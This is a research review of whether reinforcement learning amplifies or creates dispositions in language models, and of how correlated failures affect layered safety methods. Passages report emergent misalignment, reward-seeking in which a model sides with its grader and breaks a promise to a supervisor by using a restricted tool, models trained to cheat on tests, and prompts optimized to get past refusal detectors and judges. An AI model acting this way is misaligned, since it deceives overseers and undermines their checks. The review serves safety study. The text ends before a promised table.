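The main evidence that reinforcement learning selects existing solutions comes from pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct, averaged over problems. Suppose a model starts with a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems, and after training it has a 90% chance on 70 of them and a 0.1% chance on the other 30.

| | Starting model | Trained model |
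|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 5% | 63% |
| pass@256 | over 99.9% | 77% |

The trained model is far more reliable, but the starting model solves more problems if it gets enough attempts. In 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues reported a similar pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) says the trained models did much better with one attempt, but the starting models often caught up with more attempts. This suggests that training mostly made existing solutions more reliable.

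Large values of *k* can make the starting model look more capable than it is, because repeated guessing eventually hits the right answer if there are few possible answers. A model that guesses at random among 100 possible answers has a 92% chance of being right at least once in 256 attempts. Qu therefore recommends checking whether the reasoning is valid in a sample of the successful answers.

### One format takes over

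Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, controlled what their models had seen before reinforcement learning by pretraining small models from scratch on known mixtures of mathematical text. The mixtures included up to three sets of worked solutions, two in different styles of program code and one in ordinary prose, so the researchers could tell which set the format of a model's answer came from. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on GSM8K questions, rewarding only correct final answers.

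In a model with 150 million weights, one code format replaced almost every other kind of answer during the first pass over the questions. Accuracy rose fastest during that pass, but pass@64 ended slightly lower than it began. With a penalty ten times as large, the model kept some prose solutions and pass@64 stayed stable, while accuracy on single answers was similar.

Reinforcement learning "amplifies" behaviors from pretraining, as the paper's subtitle puts it, only in the loose sense of reweighting them. Amplification in the strict sense would have favored the most common format, but in one model a format that started at 28% displaced one that started at 62%. In a larger model, with a billion weights, prose took over even though it started with the smallest share.

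The format that came to dominate was usually the most accurate one, but there were exceptions. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of the rival code format in the pretraining data, the starting shares remained similar, but the rival became dominant instead. It was less accurate than the format it displaced, and the model's final accuracy was lower.

The formula for the optimum doesn't predict such a complete takeover. With a very small penalty, the optimal model drops wrong answers and keeps the correct ones in their original proportions, so a format that supplied a third of the correct answers to a question would still supply a third. Rich-get-richer dynamics may explain why one format displaced the others, but not why a less accurate format sometimes took over when it started with a similar share.

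### Choosing a strategy for each problem

Reinforcement learning can also select different strategies for different problems. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to do arithmetic with unfamiliar symbols for the numbers. Some problems gave a starting number and a list of operations and asked for the result, while others gave the result and asked for the starting number. They first trained the model on 2,048 worked examples with two to five operations, solved by forward reasoning, backward reasoning or a random mixture of the two. They then used reinforcement learning on problems with six to nine operations. The table shows accuracy on these longer problems before and after reinforcement learning.

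| Strategies in the examples | Finding the result | Finding the starting number |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 97.1% → 99.3% | 10.7% → 11.0% |
| Backward only | 11.9% → 11.6% | 38.9% → 96.0% |
| Both | 64.3% → 97.1% | 27.1% → 94.1% |

Models that had seen only one strategy never developed the other. The model that had seen both began by choosing between them at random, but within about 40 training steps it learned to use forward reasoning for one type of problem and backward reasoning for the other. Amplification would have left the even split unchanged, whereas the reward increased the use of a different strategy for each type of problem.

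Accuracy kept improving after the model had learned which strategy to use, so reinforcement learning did more than select a strategy. This further improvement required training on harder problems. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained the models only on problems with two to five operations, the two single-strategy models became slightly worse at longer problems.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested directly for amplification in the strict sense. They pretrained models on human chess games, fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then trained them with reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. If reinforcement learning had only sharpened the models' choices, the new log-probabilities of moves would have been a constant multiple of the old ones. The average slope of the new log-probabilities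 against the old increased during training, but the fit was only moderate and the slope differed widely between positions.

On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. The 5% threshold is too high to show that training added the move, since a model would usually find a 4% move within 20 attempts. Pass@16 barely improved in the larger models and sometimes fell.

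### Solutions absent from pretraining

Abdulsalam and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that reinforcement learning can add a disposition. They pretrained a small model on strings of letters and rules for rewriting them, such as replacing "dff" with "b". The model then had to reduce a long string to a single letter, writing out its steps in at most 256 tokens. The harder problems took too many single steps to fit, so the model had to combine some of them. For example, the rules "ae" → "c" and "bc" → "a" combine into "bae" → "a". The pretraining data contained only single steps, and the reward depended only on the format and the final letter.

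Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each, so its average success rate on them was probably below about 1 in 10,000. After training, it could solve problems at these levels within sixteen attempts. During training, it first became more reliable at single rewrites. Shortcuts started to spread after about 5,000 training steps and outnumbered single rewrites by about step 12,500.

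Fine-tuning on the model's own successful answers improved performance faster than GRPO at first but then leveled off. Abdulsalam and colleagues attribute the difference to GRPO's use of failed answers. Fine-tuning copies everything in a successful answer, including any invalid step, while GRPO discourages steps that are more common in failed answers.

The shortcuts also depended on pretraining, becoming common only if the pretraining data often contained several reductions in a row. In a control with about as many reductions but fewer in a row, the model used far fewer shortcuts. Reinforcement learning therefore built the new procedures from short sequences that the model had already learned.

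The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a much larger model, on simplifying logic circuits. Initial fine-tuning taught it to remove one circuit element at a time. It then solved 39 of 40 problems that fit within the length limit, but rarely solved longer ones even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts per problem. All of these solutions used a valid shortcut. In 7 of 9 circuits, the model also correctly applied a type of shortcut that training had neither demonstrated nor required.

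In these results, reinforcement learning comes close to instilling whole solutions, although the individual steps were already common. The evidence from Qwen3-4B is a little weaker, because the model's pretraining probably included Boolean algebra. Giving the logical operations meaningless names makes direct recall harder but doesn't erase what the model knows about logic.

### How much the starting model must already do

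Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) reconcile the two sets of findings in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by varying the difficulty of the training problems. They pretrained models with 100 million weights on artificial word problems that required two to ten arithmetic operations. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, which ruled out lucky guesses.

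On problems within the pretraining range, reinforcement learning improved single answers but not pass@128, as the selection account predicts. On longer problems, pass@128 improved by up to 42 points, and training on problems with 11 to 14 operations worked consistently. The starting model failed most of these but could solve some with repeated attempts. Zhang and colleagues call this range the "edge of competence". A model has little to learn from problems it always solves and gets no reward on problems it never solves.

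A second experiment varied how much pretraining data came from a new setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. Pretraining included problems with up to 20 operations in the familiar setting, but only two-operation problems in the new one. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally. When the new setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the model failed to transfer its skills there. At 1%, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 by up to 60 points, and the model could solve even the longest problems in the new setting.

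Other experiments have had conflicting results on whether a model can learn to combine skills that it has only used separately. Qu describes a 2025 study by Yuan, Chen and colleagues in which models first learned individual functions, such as f and g, and reinforcement learning then taught them to compute f(g(x)). Krishnamurthy and colleagues found no such improvement unless the examples used before reinforcement learning included some two-part problems. With those examples, reinforcement learning extended the skill to problems with three to five parts.

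Qu's experiment suggests why the results differ. It used two operations on five-digit strings. One moved the first digit to the end, and the other added 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Small models learned one or both operations from examples, and some also saw 100 or 300 combinations. Qu then tested them on 150 new combinations before and after reinforcement learning.

| Model and earlier training | pass@1 | pass@64 |
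|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, both operations | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, both operations and 100 combinations | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, both operations and 300 combinations | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B, both operations | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 50.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, one operation and 300 combinations | 0.3% → 17.2% | 3.3% → 37.6% |

The first and fourth rows differ only in the model. Both models performed each operation almost perfectly and solved none of the test combinations before training, yet only Gemma improved. Qu later found that Gemma had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts at each. It may have succeeded only six times in 128,000 attempts, but training could reward those successes. By the definition used here, reinforcement learning instilled the combinations in Gemma.

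Qu proposes predicting the effect of reinforcement learning from how often the model already produces complete solutions and how well it performs each separate skill. The first measurement predicted the results well. Qu acknowledges that the value of the second is uncertain. In the last row of the table, the model always failed the untrained operation when tested on it alone, but used it correctly in some combinations.

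Qu also counts it as amplification when training makes a rare solution common, provided the model can find that solution by sampling. Under the stricter definition, this is a push, or instilling if the solution appears only once in 100,000 attempts. So part of the dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds anything is about how to define amplification. The experimental results agree more than the conclusions drawn from them. They show that training can make a very rare solution common but needs at least an occasional success to start from.

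### The persona selection model

Honesty and helpfulness are also dispositions, but it is harder to say which ones a model already has. The persona selection model, published by Anthropic in February 2026, applies the selection account to character. Marks and colleagues say that a model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, in pretraining, and that post-training refines one of them. They call this character the Assistant and say that its traits largely determine how the system behaves.

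In a stricter version of this view, each training example is evidence about who is speaking. Suppose a model gives 1% probability to a malicious Assistant and 99% to a well-meaning one, and the malicious one is 50 times as likely to slip a security flaw into a program. Training on one program with such a flaw raises the malicious Assistant's probability to 34%. As in the formula for the optimum, training multiplies a starting probability by a factor, so a character that starts with zero probability could never emerge. Marks and colleagues think this version is probably too strong.

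The account may explain emergent misalignment, in which, for example, training on insecure code leads a model to express a wish to harm people. A person who secretly inserts security flaws is more likely to be malicious in other ways. If the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the broader misbehavior disappears, because writing it no longer suggests malice. In another experiment, a model trained to use old-fashioned names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states, as if it were the nineteenth century.

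Models' internal representations provide other evidence. Researchers found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-4o that strongly controls emergent misalignment. The same feature is active when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Another team found a direction for assistant-like behavior that also exists in the base versions of the models they studied.

Much of this evidence consists of explanations made after the fact. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so the account could also have explained a model that learned insecure coding and remained otherwise harmless. One reply is that nearly every training answer contained flaws, often for no apparent reason, which suggests more than carelessness. The evidence from bird names is harder to dismiss. Marks and colleagues also warn that the features researchers can interpret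 may be mostly those that survive from pretraining, which would bias the internal evidence toward their account.

The account allows for post-training to add new abilities and behavior. Marks and colleagues note that reinforcement learning has trained networks to superhuman strength at chess and Go without any pretraining. They also suggest that post-training could create a mechanism for choosing between characters. For example, a model trained to keep users engaged might learn to search for the character each user likes best, even if no character has engagement as a goal.

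One experiment shows that post-training affects more than the Assistant's responses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given an unfinished user message in which a coin toss would decide whether the user asks a harmless probability question or requests help poisoning a city's water. The model continued with the outcome that led to the harmless question 88% of the time and with the other outcome 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

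A major objection is that heavy reinforcement learning may distort a character instead of selecting one. Training that rewards success at long tasks could gradually weaken the Assistant's standard of honesty until it no longer counts convenient omissions as lies. The Assistant might also start gathering resources or impressing people in order to help users, then continue when this no longer helps them. The resulting character could develop from one in the pretraining data yet resemble none of the characters there. Marks and colleagues also think their account may fit less well as post-training grows. They had not noticed this happening during 2025, though this was only an impression.

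### Reward-seeking

Reinforcement learning might strengthen or create reward-seeking, a tendency for a model's behavior to depend on its representation of what its grader rewards. The grader is whatever scores the model's work. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that follows its grader behaves exactly like one that follows its developer whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

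Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by training copies of a model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred a certain behavior and another authority, such as the developer, preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The measure is

gap = (rate of the behavior if the grader prefers it) − (rate if the other authority prefers it)

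A large positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

They applied this method to several checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On 14 coding tests, the average gap in the grader's favor grew during the run. Comparisons between other authorities, including users and an invented European regulation, changed much less, so training had not simply made the model more responsive to authority in general.

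In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then received a task it could complete only with that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking at the earlier checkpoint, probably because they drew attention to honesty. The difference between the rates is therefore more informative than the rates themselves. The researchers' summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, reports a similar result on a second honesty test. The strength of the trend varied between the coding tests, though, and all the o3 checkpoints came from a single run. The checkpoints also had no safety training, so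 they may differ considerably from the o3 that OpenAI released.

To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues applied it to a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained to cheat on tests. The retrained model's average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original, so the measure responds to training that should increase reward-seeking.

The o3 results don't establish whether reinforcement learning created the tendency or strengthened one from pretraining. The earlier checkpoint already had a small gap, but it had also undergone some reinforcement learning. The persona selection model could explain the growth, since human writing contains many characters who tell examiners what they want to hear, but so could gradual distortion of the Assistant. Applying the same method to the model before any reinforcement learning would help show whether the tendency already existed.

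*Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A habit that suits one kind of task earns rewards only there, whereas reasoning about the grader can earn them on many kinds. The paper's toy model suggests that reward-seeking could start out rare and still come to dominate if training is varied enough. The model is a mathematical illustration, and the o3 experiment doesn't test it, because the researchers compared stages of one run rather than runs with different amounts of variety.

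## What amplification implies for combining safety methods

Developers usually combine several safety methods because each sometimes fails. This strategy, called defense in depth, works best when the methods fail on different inputs. If they all depend on one disposition of the model, such as refusing harmful requests, they may fail on the same inputs.

### The argument and its arithmetic

The argument against relying on such combinations has four steps:

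1. Several safety methods work by enlarging a disposition that the model already has.
2. On inputs where the model lacks that disposition, all of these methods fail.
3. Their failures therefore tend to coincide.
4. The combination therefore protects less than the product of the separate failure rates suggests.

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) illustrate the general problem by considering ten methods that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always coincide, the combination still fails 10% of the time.

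In most real combinations, the methods' failures probably partly overlap. Suppose two methods each miss 10% of harmful requests, and both always fail on the 5% of requests where the disposition is absent. Each method then misses 5.26% of the remaining requests. If those misses are independent, both methods miss the same request in 0.95 × 0.0526² = 0.26% of all cases. Together, the two methods miss about 5.3% of requests, compared with 1% if all failures were independent. The second method is still worth having because it nearly halves the misses, but a third of the same kind lowers them only to 5.01%.

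A correlation can express the same overlap. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two safeguards with miss rates p₁ and p₂, where ρ is the correlation between their misses:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two methods each have a miss rate of 10%, their joint miss rate is 1% + 9% × ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. A joint miss rate of 5.3% corresponds to a correlation of 0.47.

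### Whether the methods depend on one disposition

Strictly speaking, these methods mostly don't amplify existing dispositions. Steering usually pushes the model in a chosen direction, best-of-n selection favors whatever the scorer rewards, and heavy pruning tends to make answers more random. But the argument about combining safety methods requires only that they act through the same part of the model, so that a defect there weakens all of them.

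Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, provide some evidence of such sharing. They compared activations when a prompt told the model to comply with a request and when a prompt told it to refuse. For each of five categories of request, including copyright, deception and sexual content, they identified the two main directions in which these differences varied. They then removed one category's directions and measured how much the log-probability of "REFUSE" changed relative to "COMPLY" in every category.

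| Model | Change in the same category | Average change in the other categories | Change after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 4.06 | 3.71 | 0.013 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.03 | 4.73 | 0.025 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.11 | 2.99 | 0.021 |

The effect on other categories was more than 90% as large as the effect on the category itself. However, every prompt asked the model to begin its answer with one of the same two words, and the removed directions included those most closely tied to that choice. The experiment may therefore exaggerate how much the categories share. The influence between categories was also uneven. At one layer of Gemma 2 9B, removing the directions for deceptive requests strongly affected refusals of sexual requests, but removing the directions for sexual requests had little effect on refusals of deceptive ones.

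Dung and Mai also find that some alignment techniques share weaknesses, but they attribute this largely to a common training process. They checked seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels were all vulnerable to five of these conditions, including a model that starts pretending to be aligned early in training and work that is as hard to evaluate as to produce. Representation engineering, which includes steering, was vulnerable to only two. This analysis is theoretical, and techniques that share a weakness don't necessarily fail in the same cases.

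### What it means to lack a disposition

The second step of the argument is too strong if a model that "lacks" a disposition is one that rarely shows the behavior. Abu Shairah and colleagues' weight edit increased refusals even in models whose developers had trained them to ignore safety. If each sample has a 5% chance of producing a given response, best-of-16 sampling with a perfect scorer finds that response more than half the time.

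The step is more plausible if the model does not represent the relevant concept at all. If the model cannot distinguish a new kind of fraud from ordinary business, strengthening the link between harm and refusal cannot target the fraud. A strong enough intervention could make the model refuse the fraudulent requests, but it would refuse the ordinary ones too.

Two amplifying methods can also succeed together when each fails alone. If a model refuses a request 5% of the time and each method adds 2 to the log-odds of refusal, either method alone raises the refusal rate to 28%, but both together raise it to 74%. Two separate filters cannot do this, because a request that passes each filter also passes the pair.

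Multiplying failure rates gives the combined failure rate of separate filters with independent errors, but not of two changes to one model. Suppose a model complies with 40% of harmful requests, and either of two methods alone lowers this to 10%. If both methods push the model toward refusal, each multiplies the odds of refusal by 6. Together they raise those odds from 1.5 to 54, so the model complies 1.8% of the time. Multiplying the two failure rates gives 1%, which is too low because it counts the model's original refusals twice. A combination can therefore fail more often than the product predicts, even if the methods share no weaknesses.

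### Whether failures coincide

The closest measured match to the 5.3% in the calculation comes from language models that screen the actions of software agents. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested such judges on 560 actions that they should have blocked. Two judges that each missed 10.5% of the actions missed 5.2% together, although independent errors would have given 1.1%. To express such results as a number of independent layers, Yang uses

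n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

where *g* is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. Two independent layers give 2, and two layers with equal miss rates that always fail together give 1. These two judges come to about 1.3, as do the two hypothetical methods that share a 5% blind spot.

The judges may have failed together because some actions are hard for anyone to classify. Yang estimates that difficulty explains between 32% and 62% of the correlation between judges, depending on how one measures difficulty and counts misses. The rest could come from a shared way of judging or from difficulty that the measure did not capture.

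Alotaibi and Ahmed examined the same question with seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older model with weak safety training. They searched for prompts that would defeat each safeguard and recorded which of 100 harmful requests succeeded. The average correlation between pairs of safeguards was 0.585, excluding one safeguard that blocked almost everything. But two independent runs of the same search against the unprotected model correlated at 0.620, so the overlap can't be attributed to the safeguards themselves. Adjusting for how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model reduced the average correlation to 0.171.

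Alotaibi and Ahmed describe this as an effect of difficulty, but the rate at which an unprotected model complies with a request also measures the model's own disposition toward that request. The adjustment therefore removes the effect of disposition, which is the cause proposed in the argument, so the result doesn't necessarily count against the argument. To separate the two explanations, researchers could put the same safeguards around several models and check whether they fail on the same requests for every model or on different requests for different models.

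### Why order matters

If one method adds to the log-odds and another multiplies them, the result depends on which comes first. Take a model that refuses 30% of harmful requests, which is −0.85 in log-odds. Adding 1 and then doubling gives 0.31, or a refusal rate of 58%. Doubling first and then adding 1 gives −0.69, or 33%. For a multiplier *k* and a push *c*, the two orders give:

Add, then multiply: k × (L + c) = kL + kc

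Multiply, then add: kL + c

The results differ by (k − 1) × c, whatever the starting point. At a starting refusal rate of 20%, the same two operations raise the rate to 32% in one order and lower it to 14.5% in the other. Order doesn't matter when both operations are pushes or both are multiplications.

Developers cannot always choose the order in which methods act. Temperature acts after steering, so a low temperature also magnifies the effect of steering. Training a sharper distribution into the weights and then steering the model would be closer to the opposite order.

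Experiments confirm that order can matter, though not always for this reason. In *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) tested 417 combinations of compression, knowledge editing (which changes particular facts) and unlearning (which removes unwanted knowledge). When they used Wanda to remove a quarter of Llama 3 8B's weights and MEMIT to edit facts, the success score for the edits differed by 0.24 between the two orders, on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly differed, so using that test alone would not have revealed the problem.

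Edits generally survived better when they were made after pruning, while unlearning generally worked better before it. These results are a reason to doubt Hasan and colleagues' untested suggestion that pruning combines easily with other defenses, although the experiments did not measure refusals.

A second defense can also undo part of the first. In *Defenses at Odds*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained six models with pairs of defenses against different risks, which were harmful answers, disclosure of memorized data and stereotypes. In 57 of 144 ordered pairs, the second defense reduced its target risk but weakened the earlier protection. In Llama 3.2 1B, a privacy defense undid 31% of the benefit of earlier safety training. When the privacy defense came first, the safety training slightly strengthened the privacy protection.

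Meng and colleagues trained each combination only once, so some of the 57 conflicts may be chance. But adversarial safety training, which teaches a model to resist disturbances to its inputs, reversed 19% to 72% of the benefit of an earlier fairness defense in all twelve cases. This differs from coincident failure because the first defense worked until the second one damaged it.

### Two methods with the same aim

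A direct test of the argument would apply two methods with the same aim, separately and then together, and check whether they fail on the same inputs. Few such tests exist. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (Yan and Yao, 2026) comes close. It compares steering, prompts with hints about pitfalls, and both together on five kinds of security weakness in code written by Llama 3.1 8B. The score is the share of programs that work correctly multiplied by the share with no detected weakness.

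Combining hints with steering beat hints alone on three of the five weaknesses but beat steering alone on only two. For code that loads untrusted data unsafely, the score was 20.8% with no intervention, 13.8% with hints, 94.1% with steering and 52.6% with both. In that case, the hints led to fewer detected weaknesses but many more programs that did not work.

Hints and steering shifted the model's activations in nearly perpendicular directions. Yan and Yao call the two methods complementary, but the scores only partly support this. Methods that act in different directions can still combine badly. Bigelow and colleagues found that the effects of prompts and steering simply add for personas, but this evidently does not hold for this score. The comparison is biased toward steering alone, because the researchers chose the steering settings on the test questions and kept them for the combination.

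A related experiment in *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combined seven steering vectors, each for a different category of harm, such as privacy violations or violence. The method uses the model's activations to estimate how strongly each category applies to a prompt, and weights the vectors accordingly. The table shows the share of 1,400 harmful requests that received a safe response.

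| Steering | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general direction | 88.0% | 87.9% | 96.2% |
| Only the highest-risk category's direction | 93.1% | 90.6% | 97.3% |
| All seven directions, equal weights | 91.9% | 90.1% | 96.2% |
| All seven directions, weighted by risk | 93.8% | 92.7% | 97.5% |

Using all seven weighted directions instead of only the most relevant one gained between 0.2 and 2.1 percentage points. If the directions all act on one disposition to respond safely, the gains should be small. But they may also have been small because many requests involved mainly one kind of harm, so the other directions were barely relevant. With equal weights, all three models were slightly less safe using all seven directions than using the best single one.

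Wang and colleagues also tested 628 prompts that each combined two to five kinds of harm. Without steering, Qwen3 8B responded safely to 83.3% of them, and the weighted method raised this to 88.9%. Four of nine other steering methods did worse than no steering, with the lowest at 78.2%.

### Side effects on other safety measures

Testing each method only on its own target can also make a combination look safer than it is. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (*SteeringSafety*, 2026) applied five steering methods to three models and measured the effects in nine areas of safety. They steered the models to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less social bias, and summarized the side effects as the root mean square of the changes on datasets outside the target area.

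Social behaviors, such as flattering the user or prolonging the conversation, were the most vulnerable, with declines of up to 76%. Reasoning scores barely changed. Steering against hallucination moved political opinions to the right in one model and to the left in another. Steering Llama 3.1 8B to stay closer to the facts in its prompt also made the model more willing to answer harmful requests and more likely to agree with toxic statements. Applying the steering only to prompts that resembled the target cases reduced side effects overall but did not prevent this one.

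Siu and colleagues steered only away from refusal, partly because steering toward it is known to make models refuse everything. Their results therefore show that safety behaviors affect one another, but not how strengthening refusal would affect the other behaviors.

False refusals accumulate too, because a request must pass every layer. If two filters each block 5% of harmless requests independently, together they block 9.75%. If they make the same mistakes, they still block only 5%, so overlapping errors mean fewer false refusals. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, all seven safeguards together wrongly refused 83% of harmless test requests, compared with the 60% that separate measurements had suggested.

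### Safeguards outside the model

The argument may not apply to a method that does not rely on the model's own disposition. Yang's system included 174 rules that search the text of a proposed action for dangerous patterns. The rules missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions and one judge missed 10.5%, but together they missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. However, an additional set of rules reduced the rule layer's misses by a fifth without catching any action that a panel of three judges had missed.

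A separately trained classifier can have a similar advantage. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's main test, a guard model with 8 billion weights, fine-tuned to recognize unsafe prompts and responses, cut the success rate of attacks from 74% to 3%. A simpler detector that read Vicuna's own activations blocked 89% of plain harmful requests but none of the prompts optimized to get past it. The detector depended on Vicuna's internal representation of harm, which the optimized prompts shifted into the range of harmless requests. The guard model blocked 96% of the prompts optimized against it.

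However, separate training does not make errors independent. Yang's judges tended to miss the same actions even though they came from more than one company. A safeguard that does well on one test also doesn't necessarily do well on another. The guard model let through 19% of attempts that used a different method of attack, and Yang's rules missed 52.9% of a collection of unfamiliar actions.

A classifier is least certain to avoid the assistant's failures when both come from the same pretrained model. Christian and colleagues found that reward models keep some of the leanings of the models they are built on, and safety classifiers might do the same. Suppose the two methods that together miss 5.3% of harmful requests are combined with a classifier that misses 10%. The overall miss rate depends on how the classifier performs on the 5% of requests where both methods always fail.

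| Classifier's miss rate on those requests | Missed by all three |
|---|---|
| 10%, the same as elsewhere | 0.5% |
| 50% | 2.5% |
| 100% | 5.0% |

Neither Yang nor Alotaibi and Ahmed tested how much sharing a pretrained model increases this overlap. Researchers could measure it by training two classifiers on the same examples, one from the assistant's own base model and one from an unrelated model, and comparing which of the assistant's failures each catches.

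## What amplification implies for weakly aligned models

A second safety method adds less when it fails in the same cases as the first. In a weakly aligned model, which gives the wanted response less than half the time, even the first method may do harm, because amplification would strengthen the wrong disposition. How much this matters depends on which models start below half and what can raise them above it.

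### Two kinds of weakly aligned model

The phrase "weakly aligned base model" can refer to a pretrained model with no assistant training or to an assistant with slight safety training. The pretrained model only continues text, so it has no settled way of responding to requests. The assistant answers users but complies with many harmful requests. Papers sometimes call such an assistant a base model only because their intervention starts from it.

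Mistral's small chat models are weakly aligned. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70% of clearly harmful requests. Amplification would, on average, make this model comply with more of them. The prediction is less clear for a pretrained model, because its refusal rate depends heavily on the text around the request.

### Refusal before post-training

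*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) states that base models do not refuse harmful requests. It also finds that harmful requests, but not harmless ones, move a base model's activations along the direction that controls refusal in the chat version. This suggests that safety training attaches refusals to a representation the model already learned in pretraining.

Later that year, *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) found that refusals themselves can appear before post-training. The researchers gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and their chat versions at temperature 0, and counted a response as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I cannot". On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests and the chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing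 indiscriminately.

Adding a refusal direction to the base models' activations raised their refusal rate on harmful requests to over 88%. Removing the direction nearly eliminated refusals in two of them, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B. Kissane and colleagues conclude that chat training strengthened a mechanism these two models already had.

The two models may have learned that mechanism from text written by chat assistants. Both came out after ChatGPT, when its refusals had already spread across the web. Developers also increasingly filter pretraining data or add synthetic text to it. The third model, LLaMA 1 7B, was trained on data that predates ChatGPT. It still refused about half of the requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, and removing the direction did not stop them.

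Pythia 12B, an older model with publicly known training data, refused 13% of requests. With a system prompt describing a helpful, polite assistant, it refused 100%, although many of these refusals only claimed that the model did not understand or was unable to help. Since one short prompt changed the rate this much, it is doubtful that a base model has a single refusal rate.

### The argument

The argument against amplifying a weakly aligned model has two premises and a conclusion:

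1. An amplifier enlarges whichever of two opposed dispositions is stronger.
2. In a weakly aligned model, the unwanted disposition is stronger.
3. Amplifying such a model is therefore useless or harmful until something else has shifted the balance.

If "amplify" is used in its strict sense, both premises are true by definition and the conclusion follows. Doubling the log-odds of refusal lowers a model's refusal rate from 30% to 15.5%, which is plainly harmful, or from 1% to 0.01%, which most tests would not detect.

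If the balance is shifted first, amplification raises the model's percentage further only if the shift is large enough. Adding 1.5 to the log-odds raises the 30% model to 66%, and doubling the log-odds then raises it to 79%. Adding only 0.5 raises it to 41%, and doubling then lowers it to 33%. The shift must exceed 0.85, the amount that brings the model to even odds, for doubling to raise the percentage.

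The argument applies only to methods that amplify, so its practical importance depends on the experiments. The table lists results for models that started at or below even odds.

| Intervention and model | Before | After | Fits the argument? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light pruning, Mistral Instruct v0.2 | Few jailbreaks refused | No improvement | Yes, but so does a small push |
| Training on majority votes, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82% complied | 94% complied | Yes |
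| Training on majority votes, Qwen2.5 0.5B | 74% complied | 0% complied | No |
| Safety direction added to weights, Dolphin Llama 3.2 1B | 23.5% refused | 46.0% refused | No |
| Steering, three base models | 48% refused | Over 88% refused | No |

Amplification specifically predicts only the rise from 82% to 94%, and noise could explain part of that rise. The argument is a sound warning about interventions that truly amplify existing dispositions, but it gives little reason to expect steering to fail in a model with weak safety training.

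### Alignment pretraining

Pretraining is the earliest point at which a developer can shift the balance. Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, varying only what the data contained about AI. They used four mixtures:

- **Unfiltered:** ordinary web text and other standard training data.
- **Filtered:** the same data without documents that matched a list of AI-related terms, which removed about 9% of it.
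- **Misalignment upsampled:** unfiltered data plus about 1% synthetic documents in which an AI system faces a high-stakes decision and takes the misaligned action.
- **Alignment upsampled:** unfiltered data plus about 1% synthetic documents in which the AI system takes the aligned action.

All four models then went through the same post-training, which was fine-tuning on about 2.15 million conversations followed by training on about 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The table shows how often each model, given two actions, chose the misaligned one. For the test after post-training, a system prompt described a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

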